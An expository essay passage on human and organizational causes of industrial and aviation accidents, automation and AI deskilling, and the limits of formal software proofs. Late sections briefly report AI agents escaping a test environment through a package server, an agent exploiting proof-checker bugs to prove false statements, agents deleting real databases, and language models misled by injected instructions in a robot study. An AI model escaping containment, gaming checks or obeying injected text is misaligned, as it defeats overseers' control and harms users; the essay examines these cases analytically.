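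Equipment therefore ranks first only because of how the researchers drew the categories. They define the integrity of equipment partly by how well a plant inspects, tests and maintains it. A pipe that bursts after ten years without inspection could count as an equipment failure, even if a manager cancelled the inspections. People are also responsible for missing or incorrect procedures. Counting both the equipment and procedure categories as human and organizational causes nearly triples the share of those causes.

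| What counts as human or organizational | Releases | Share of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Human and organizational factors only | 19 | 23% |
| Operating procedures as well | 30 | 37% |
| Asset integrity as well, if neglect explains every case | 52 | 64% |

The last row includes some failures that people did not cause, since some valves fail despite good maintenance. It also leaves out headings such as design and contractor management, which involve people's decisions.

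Choosing a single primary factor understates the role of management because it favors the most direct cause, as the "critical reason" does in the American road survey. Safety culture, for instance, was a secondary factor in some releases but never the primary one. A weak safety culture will rarely be the most direct cause of a release. The researchers also worked from short summaries of incidents that the agency had decided not to investigate fully, and short investigations seldom examine decisions made at head office.

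Maintenance work played a part in 34 of the releases, or 42 percent. In these cases people were working on the equipment, which is a different problem from neglected maintenance. In Charleston, Tennessee, for example, a contractor opened a line against the plant's rules and released silicon tetrachloride. It was unclear whether the contractor or the plant's staff should have made sure the pipe was clean and isolated. Keeping equipment reliable takes a lot of maintenance, so some human errors result from efforts to prevent mechanical failures.

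The mistakes also differed from those in airline crashes, where slips in practised tasks were the most common kind. Of the 34 human failures that Al-Douri and colleagues classified, 17 were failures of decision, such as choosing the wrong strategy or deliberately skipping a step, and ten were failures in carrying out an action. The two classification schemes are not the same, but if the difference is real, designers have a harder problem, because equipment can catch a slip more easily than a bad plan.

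### Serious accidents and ordinary ones

Figures from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, show how much the share of accidents attributed to human error depends on which accidents analysts count. NOPSEMA's *Human factors in accident investigations* (2025) reports that "human performance difficulties" were a root cause in 48 percent of all safety occurrences that companies reported, but in 81 percent of those with a serious injury. The paper is dated December 2025, but its percentages appear to be as old as the "most recent" performance report it cites, which came out in 2015 and covers the years to 2014.

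The percentages are compatible because serious injuries made up only about 75 of roughly 4,000 occurrences, so they hardly affect the overall figure. One reason for the gap may be that a serious injury requires somebody to be close to the equipment, often working on it, while a leak can happen on an empty deck. Another is that investigators probably look harder for human causes when someone has been badly hurt. The percentages can't show how much of the gap comes from the accidents themselves and how much from the way they were investigated.

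Procedures, work direction and "human engineering" (how well equipment suits the people using it) were among the five most common causes of accidents on Australian platforms in every year from 2005 to 2014. Organizations largely control all three. Equipment defects were in the top five only in 2005 and 2007, so broken parts may have become a less common cause. However, design was in the top five every year from 2009, and investigators may have begun to describe some of the same failures as design faults.

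### Two larger collections

European countries report chemical accidents and near misses to a shared database called eMARS. In *Contributions and Consequences Coming from Human and Organizational Factors to the Accidents*, Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2022) studied 532 of its reports, apparently out of 1,128. They found human error in 40 percent and put the share for organizational factors at 93 percent.

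The researchers kept only reports that named a human or organizational cause, so neither figure measures how often people cause chemical accidents. The 93 percent is also a share of entries in the organizational column, and one accident can have several entries. By the paper's counts, about 87 percent of the 532 reports kept named an organizational factor. Of all 1,128 reports, 19 percent named human error and 41 percent named an organizational factor. Those two shares may be too low, since a field can be empty because nobody looked for that kind of cause.

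The selection causes less bias in comparisons within the 532 reports. Organizational factors, which include plant design, appear in 461 of them, and operator error appears in 199.

*Learning from major accidents to improve system design* (2016), by Moura, Beer and colleagues, covers 238 major accidents from 1953 to 2013. About two-thirds came from oil, gas and chemicals, and the rest included 23 nuclear and 13 aviation accidents. The researchers read the investigation reports and recorded which of 53 factors were present in each accident, without having to pick a main one. Organizational factors were present in 95 percent of the accidents, technological factors in 82 percent, and human factors, mostly mistaken actions by front-line staff, in 57 percent. Equipment had failed in 55 percent.

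In these figures, organizations contributed to nearly every accident, and equipment still failed in more than half. This counts against the idea that people dominate accident records because equipment has become reliable. A high human and organizational share is not evidence that the equipment is reliable, or that improving it would achieve little. If each equipment failure was necessary for its accident, perfect equipment would have prevented 55 percent of the accidents.

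Accidents with a single kind of cause were rare. Of the 238, only two involved human factors alone, and nine involved technology alone. Moura and colleagues stress a link between operators' errors and bad design. Design failures occurred in about 73 percent of the accidents with such errors and, judging from their totals, in about 57 percent of the others, so the link is weaker than the 73 percent alone suggests.

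### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the explosion to a 170-foot tower that separated a liquid fuel mixture into lighter and heavier parts. Workers were restarting the tower after a month of maintenance. Liquid was supposed to enter near the middle while the heavier part drained through a valve at the bottom.

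1. During the night, an operator filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge, which covered only part of the lowest nine feet. One high-level alarm came on. A separate backup alarm stayed silent, probably because its parts were worn, and nobody noticed.
2. The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator at the control board closed the outlet valve.
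3. Liquid then flowed in for more than three hours with almost none coming out. Nobody had calibrated the gauge for the density of the hot liquid, and its reading fell from 97 to 78 percent of its range. By 1:04 p.m. the true level was 158 feet.
4. The tower overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened the relief valves. These sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air. It shot out of the stack like a geyser, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded, most likely when an idling truck backfired. Everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

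The written procedure told operators to fill only to the middle of the gauge's range and to leave the outlet valve on automatic. But crews had exceeded the range in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, counting this one. They knew too little liquid could damage a furnace but seem not to have realized how dangerous too much could be. Managers had the computer records of these startups and still certified the procedure as up to date every year.

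The crew also worked under conditions set by supervisors and managers. Workers had reported the faulty gauge, but supervisors put off the repair because the maintenance schedule was too tight. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Running his three units took about 10.5 hours of each shift, even in routine operation. A 2001 review had called for a second board operator during startups, but managers did not provide one for this part of the unit.

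BP had ordered a 25 percent cost cut in 1999 and wanted another 25 percent in 2005. After the first cut, the refinery merged two control-board jobs into one. Its central training staff had fallen from 28 to eight. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option.

Under a 2004 strategy document, managers facing costly regulation would rely where possible on "more people dependant and operational controls" instead of new hardware. The share of accidents attributed to human error partly reflects decisions like this one, because a company that gives operators a job that an automatic shutoff could do will have more accidents that investigators can attribute to operators.

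The final report of BP's own investigation, by contrast, upheld the company's earlier view that failures by personnel had played a major role, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) explains that the report also named underlying system causes and listed trailer siting and stack design among the critical factors. The two investigations therefore examined many of the same causes and differed mainly in emphasis. An analyst who had to choose one primary factor could plausibly file Texas City under human factors, asset integrity or operating procedures, the three largest categories in the study of 81 releases.

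### What proved software could have stopped

Proving the refinery's control software correct would not have removed any of these causes. The investigators criticized a control screen that showed the flow in and the flow out on separate pages, but that was a design flaw rather than a programming error. The computer's high-level alarm came on at 72 percent and stayed on throughout. The alarm that failed was a separate mechanical device. Texas City was typical in this respect. Moura and colleagues found software faults in only six of the 238 accidents they studied, though some of those plants were too old to have had much software.

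Software that automatically stopped the inflow at a high level might have prevented the explosion, but the tower had no such shutoff. Suppose engineers had added one and proved that it stopped the inflow whenever the gauge read above 72 percent. It would have worked even with the faulty gauge, because the reading never dropped that low. But crews often went above 72 percent on purpose, so they would probably have wanted an override or a higher limit. With the limit at 100 percent, the shutoff would have worked as proved but never stopped the inflow, because the faulty gauge did not read above 100 percent even as the tower filled to the top.

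A better rule would compare the liquid going in with the liquid coming out. The outflow meter was also wrong, showing 4,300 barrels a day when little or nothing was flowing, but the imbalance would still have been obvious. The tower was 12.5 feet across, so each foot of height held about 22 barrels. The level rose by about 145 feet in a little over three hours, or roughly 24,000 barrels a day, although some of the rise came from the liquid expanding as it warmed. If the inflow meter was accurate, software that stopped the flow in response to the imbalance would very likely have kept the operator's mistake from hurting anyone.

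Someone would still have had to request an automatic shutoff at Texas City, and the case for one was already public. In 1994, operators at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for hours while its outlet was shut, and an explosion followed. The British safety regulator recommended automatic shutoffs and addressed its lessons to the industry, including BP. The lack of a shutoff at Texas City was an organizational failure that software could have remedied.

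A shutoff would not have given the operator a day off, moved the trailers or replaced the drum, but these failings would have mattered much less that day if the inflow had stopped. They would have remained, and could have contributed to a later accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the agency had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by March 2025. The one still open would require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts.

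### The three industries compared

The percentages below can't be ranked against each other, because some are shares of accidents and others are shares of causes.

| Industry and source | What the analysts counted | Human and organizational share | Who carries most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (Baker and colleagues) | 558 US mishaps, 1983–2002 | Pilot error in 42% at the start, 25% by the end | Unknown; the count covers only pilots |
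| Aviation (Holloway and Johnson) | Causes and factors in major US reports | About 85% | Organizations, 48% against 37% for individuals |
| Nuclear (NRC) | 48 near misses at US plants | 77% of events | Organizations; operations staff made 27% of the errors |
| Chemical, US (Al-Douri and colleagues) | Primary factor in 81 releases | 23% to 64% | Unknown; one category combines them |
| Chemical, Europe (Yang and colleagues) | 532 reports naming a human or organizational cause | 100%, by selection | Organizations, 87% against 37% for operator error |

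Comparing operators with organizations is safer within a single row, where the same analysts applied the same rules to both. In all three rows that allow this comparison, organizations account for a larger share than operators. Part of the difference in the nuclear and European rows arises because design and maintenance count as organizational. Still, if these records are a guide to AI, deployers and developers should account for more of the residual than authorized users.

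## How automation changes the errors people make

Some human errors, such as misjudging a thunderstorm, were there all along and became more visible as machines stopped failing. Other errors in modern accident reports must have arrived with the equipment, since a pilot can't misread an autopilot on an aircraft that has none. The argument about AI covers only the first kind.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

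Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the best-known case that automation can create problems for the people who supervise it. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate.
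2. Most of what is left consists of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become a beginner again.
4. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.
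5. They are also bad at watching. Even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

Operators who take over suddenly also lack recent knowledge of the process. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time for this.

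An alarm can monitor a process, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. At Texas City, the tower's backup alarm did not sound, and nobody noticed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

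This short theoretical paper draws on a few earlier studies and does not show that automation causes more accidents than it prevents. As with mishandled engine failures, accidents from failed takeovers become rarer as long as operators lose skill more slowly than the equipment improves. If automatic systems fail a tenth as often and operators become three times as likely to mishandle a failure, these accidents still fall by 70 percent.

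### Losing track of the machine

*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one state but it is actually in another, as when someone types a password without realizing that caps lock is on. A typical airliner has about 25 automatic flight modes that pilots can confuse, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers had found that some pilots wrongly believed every mode for controlling height followed the altitudes in the programmed flight plan.

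Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood these modes. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about an hour. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this kind of cockpit, and the other six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included unusual events in the flight and asked the pilots questions during it.

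Most pilots handled routine jobs such as changing the route well. They did much worse when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically, and below 64 knots it pushes the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step and said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, which would have been a good answer with the autothrottle off.

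When the researchers asked specifically about disconnecting it, three of the 16 realized their mistake. Two others said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. That might have worked, and the pilots were describing the procedure rather than carrying it out, so the experiment does not show that all 16 would have run off the runway. Sarter and Woods also chose events likely to expose misunderstandings, so the 80 percent does not measure how often such errors happen in service.

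Later in the flight, the simulator lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right display. The main sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared. Sarter and Woods blamed both poor feedback from the equipment and gaps in pilots' knowledge of it. The modes can also change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude.

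An experiment at MIT tested more directly whether pilots would notice a wrong mode. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to a mode that holds a chosen *speed* of descent, and the aircraft began to drop too fast. Ten of the 12 did not notice before the aircraft was well off its path. Because the experimenter chose the wrong mode, the result shows how hard the error is to catch, not how often pilots make it.

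Designers can make such errors less likely with clearer displays and fewer modes. They can also use formal methods to search for some of the traps before anyone flies the aircraft.

### Trusting it too much

*Over-reliance* means depending on a machine more than its performance justifies, for example by no longer checking its work. Unlike in mode confusion, the operator may know exactly what the machine is supposed to do.

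*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the percentage switched between high and low every ten minutes.

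After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. They therefore seem to have neglected the system because they had other things to do, which is a fairly sensible response to a machine that always behaves the same way.

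The second result also limits Bainbridge's claim that people are hopeless at monitoring. It does not contradict her, because each session lasted only half an hour, about as long as she thought attention could last. But supervisors rarely have only one thing to watch, whether they are pilots or users who approve an AI agent's requests between other jobs.

Making the machine less reliable on purpose might keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it.

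### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

- At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Without reliable speed readings, the flight computers also stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.
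- The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.
- A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. Neither pilot mentioned it.
- The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.
- It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

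The first loss of speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its usual pitch and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed more or less required. The copilot's inputs destabilized the aircraft, and a report of this kind could easily give pilot error as the whole explanation.

But the automation made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, yet the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The messages also kept changing as the crew tried to read them.

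The stall warning was worse because the correct response to the stall could set it off. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated measurements of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the copilot responded to the alarm by pulling up.

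The crew's lack of practice only partly fits the idea that skills fade, because the copilots had never had the chance to develop the skills they needed. Neither had trained in flight for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude, because airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand there. They had done their few stall exercises at low altitude in a simulator, expecting the warning.

Other crews that lost their speed readings had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the BEA thought another crew might well react the same way. However, those crews' aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so how this crew handled its aircraft still mattered.

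The aviation industry had classified a complete loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, the third most severe category. In doing so, it assumed that pilots would keep control, diagnose the problem quickly and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that these assumptions did not hold in the accident.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing made a similar assumption about the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

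The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. Two sensors measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS acted if *either* sensor read above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

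On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automatic flight control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor, but the aircraft was still set to fly nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling back. About half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the motor was working again and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

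Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests a programming error. The software received a high reading and did what Boeing had designed it to do.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't and had classified this as "major", the same category as the loss of airspeed on the A330. It assumed that pilots would easily recognize the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, immediately trim away the extra force and follow a procedure they had memorized. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

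Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but the test left out much of what would make a real failure confusing. It moved the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would, instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts about conflicting speed readings and conflicting altitude readings. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

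The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft by using the cutout switches, and landed safely. But even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The captain used the switches only after MCAS had acted several times, then turned the motor back on and had to cut it out again. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the agency was examining the assumptions and had not analyzed the pilots' actions.

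Even if engineers had proved that the MCAS code met its specification, both aircraft would still have crashed with the code working as specified. A better specification could have prevented the crashes. For example, a rule that disabled MCAS whenever the sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees would have kept it from acting on either flight, and engineers could have proved that the code followed that rule.

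A belief about how pilots will react is much harder to prove. Boeing could have tested its belief more realistically by exposing pilots to the faulty sensor and all the alarms it triggered. But a study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that there was no method for evaluating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop one.

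The false belief about pilots was itself a latent error, but designers and regulators made it, not users.

### Skill loss with AI

Researchers have begun to test whether people who work with AI lose skill or never acquire it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are useful to study because many now have software that marks possible growths on the screen, and researchers can count how many growths the doctors find with and without it.

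*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of doctors' unassisted examinations before and after they began to use AI routinely. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study had no control group, so differences in patients or working conditions between the two periods could explain some of the fall.

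A trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
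|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting performance, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, proportionally nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

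Training with AI may even help doctors work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI later did better on their own, though the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

There is also evidence that people rely too much on AI. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that bad advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The evidence of harm comes from small or weakly designed studies, so he does not think it shows how large or lasting the effect is.

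Experiments on learning show more clearly that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes several of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In an experiment with 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved performance at first but reduced it by about 0.42 standard deviations after the help ended.

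These results are easier to reconcile given what people asked the AI to do. In the first two experiments, people tended to learn more when they used AI to explain ideas than when they had it do the work. In the larger trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to learn may have asked for explanations more often, so the comparisons do not prove that changing how someone uses AI would change how much they learn.

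Two other studies have the same difficulty. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests.

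Most of these learning experiments measure whether people acquire a skill, while the colonoscopy studies measure whether experienced doctors keep one. Bainbridge worried about both. She suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

### More errors removed than added

Fatal accidents became much rarer with each new generation of jets, despite mode confusion and fading skills. Automation contributed because autopilots don't get tired, and terrain warnings and envelope protection prevent mistakes that used to kill people. Training and regulation also helped.

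AI has also improved overall results in some medical detection tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent. In a randomized trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Even if doctors lose some unassisted skill, their patients may be better off while the software is available and working, though the loss would matter most when the software fails or is unavailable.

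The number of human errors depends partly on the design of the equipment. Air France 447 might have ended differently if the display had told the crew that the speed readings disagreed, and the 737 MAX crews would not have had to fight MCAS if it had compared its two sensors. Some errors, such as a clerk's choice of the wrong supplier, would remain under almost any design. The others come partly from the design, and their number changes with it, so nobody can estimate how many there will be with AI from the error rates of pilots who used different equipment.

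Better components could also make some human errors more common. Proving that a component meets its specification makes a system more consistent, and people in the 1993 experiment were worst at catching failures when the system's reliability was constant. If proofs remove most faults in AI software and leave mainly gaps in its specifications, users will see fewer failures and may be less ready to catch those that still occur.

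## What a component proof covers and whether it can reach the operator

The third premise of the argument about AI is that a component proof cannot reduce human and organizational failures. The earlier cases of the B-17's landing gear and the Texas City tower are evidence against this premise, since proved software could have kept an operator's mistake from hurting anyone. But nobody wrote those proofs, and how much existing proofs can reduce human failures depends on what they assume.

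### The form of a proof

Every component proof shows that if assumptions *A* hold, program *P* satisfies specification *S*. In a lift, *P* might be the program that controls the motor, and *S* the rule that the motor never runs unless the door sensor reads "closed". *A* would include the assumption that the processor executes the program correctly.

Testers can try only some of the ways people might press the buttons, but a proof covers all of them. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains how a finite proof can do this. Engineers look for an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, that no single step can make false, and that rules out the forbidden event. The lift's motor is off at the start. If the program turns it on only when the sensor reads "closed", and turns it off in the same step as the reading changes, no step can break the rule. The rule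 therefore holds for any number of steps, so engineers don't have to trace individual journeys.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before such a proof guarantees anything about a real system:

1. The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The specification expresses what people meant by "safe".
4. The deployed system can do nothing that the mathematical model of it cannot.

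The first condition failed in 2026 for Lean, a proof checker that AI companies use heavily. Its developers fixed one such bug in one release and three in a later one. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of the bugs to prove a false statement.

The fourth condition can fail even when the mathematics is correct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment through a server that supplied software packages. The environment's testers had treated the server only as a source of packages, but the agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption about the server would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

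Even a program that meets its specification may not do what people want. Jackson (2005), in *dependable software*, a conference talk, gives the missing step as a formula:

ENV ∧ SPEC ⇒ REQ

The environment and the specification together must imply the requirement. The requirement is about the world, for example that the lift never crushes anybody, while the specification covers only the motor and the sensor reading. To derive the requirement from the specification, an engineer has to assume that the sensor detects a half-open door and that no caretaker has taped over it.

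Every operator, like the caretaker, is part of the environment. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), from a committee that Jackson chaired, urges engineers to treat software's users as an integral part of the system. A safety argument that assumes less about those people can remain valid despite more human error.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The best-known component proof concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It keeps programs apart and controls which of them can use which parts of the computer's memory. Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009. It shows that about 8,700 lines of code in the language C do what a mathematical specification requires. The original proof assumed that:

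- the compiler translated the C code correctly into instructions for the processor
- about 600 lines of code in a lower-level language were correct
- the code that starts the kernel set everything up properly
- the processor and memory worked as their documentation describes
- no other device wrote directly to memory behind the kernel's back

A later proof for some processors compares the specification with the translated instructions themselves, which removes the compiler from the list.

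Nothing on the list concerns the user, so the kernel meets its specification whatever the user does. But people decide which programs may use which parts of memory, and the kernel enforces even their bad decisions. If an engineer mistakenly lets a car's music player write to the brake controller's memory, a correct kernel will allow it.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which is one reason few companies have tried anything similar. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for some of this work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false.

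The effort these proofs took can't be compared directly with the effort for seL4, because most of them probably establish much less. For example, the proof for one library shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but those programs could still give wrong answers. Even so, proofs for 123 libraries in one project suggest that the effort of proving will soon be less of an obstacle than deciding what to prove.

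AI can help with that decision too, but if it writes both the specification and the proof, it could choose a specification so weak that any program would meet it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used language models to write both for a small piece of agent software. To guard against this, they restricted the information the models had when writing the safety properties, and rejected specifications that did not distinguish good behaviour from bad.

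### A count of computer-related deaths

In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie came closest to measuring how much harm proofs about programs could have prevented. He counted about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths worldwide up to the end of 1992, plus or minus 1,000. He attributed more than 90 percent to the interaction between people and computers, about 4 percent to physical faults such as electromagnetic interference, and no more than 3 percent, or about 30 deaths, to software errors.

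MacKenzie's count is weak evidence, though at face value it strongly supports the third premise, since perfect software would have saved about 30 people out of 1,100. The count also fits the industrial record, in which Moura and colleagues rarely found software faults.

Of the 30 people killed by software errors, 28 were American soldiers who died in February 1991, when a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit their barracks. The Patriot's calculation of time became less accurate the longer the system ran, and this battery had been running for about 100 hours. Its designers had expected crews to move it often and restart it. Engineers trying to prove the software correct might have found the error, but they might instead have assumed that crews would restart the system every day, in which case the proof would have held without preventing the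 deaths.

The other two deaths came from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Jackson puts the death toll at more than three, so sources disagree on the number even in this famous case.

The large category is no easier to interpret. It includes the 290 people on Iran Air flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. A clearer display of its altitude might have helped. MacKenzie acknowledged that the data were insufficient, and found that technical design faults were seldom the only cause of a death. A better specification might therefore have prevented some of the deaths in the 90 percent, but proving that the software met its existing specification would not have prevented them.

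The count is also more than thirty years old, and computers have since spread to most hospital equipment and nearly every office. Later figures haven't settled the matter. Jackson's talk listed annual American deaths from several causes, including at least 44,000 from medical errors, but put a question mark beside software. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, cite one study in which computers played a part in 0.2 percent of reported medical incidents and another in which the figure was almost 25 percent of medication errors. Differences in reporting rules and definitions probably explain much of that gap. Staff are seldom trained to recognize computer faults, so they may report one as their own mistake.

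### The wrong database

A proof can hold completely while a user's mistake does all the damage. Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete databases, but only after the user confirms. The specification might read:

For every database *d* and time *t*, if the agent deletes *d* at time *t*, the user confirmed the deletion of *d* before *t*.

The invariant is that every database the agent has deleted is on the list of confirmed databases. It is true at the start, when the agent has deleted nothing. If the software checks the list before each deletion, no step can make the invariant false. The proof covers every message the language model could produce, including malicious ones.

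Now a user wants to delete a test copy called "orders-test". The agent asks for permission to delete "orders-live", and the user, expecting the question, confirms without reading the name. The agent deletes the company's real orders, yet the proof still holds. This case is imaginary, but AI agents have deleted real databases.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) shows the same limit in a real design, a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. A person confirms and signs a mission, such as carrying a package to Room 101, and the gate compares every action the model proposes with the signed mission. If the robot's camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Room 103, the model may propose going there, but the gate will reject the new destination.

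The researchers proved that the gate accepts only actions within the signed mission, provided nobody can forge signatures and the gate checks actions correctly. They also attacked two language models 240 times with false instructions. The models proposed 109 actions outside the mission, and the gate rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the gate works against outsiders who try to mislead the model.

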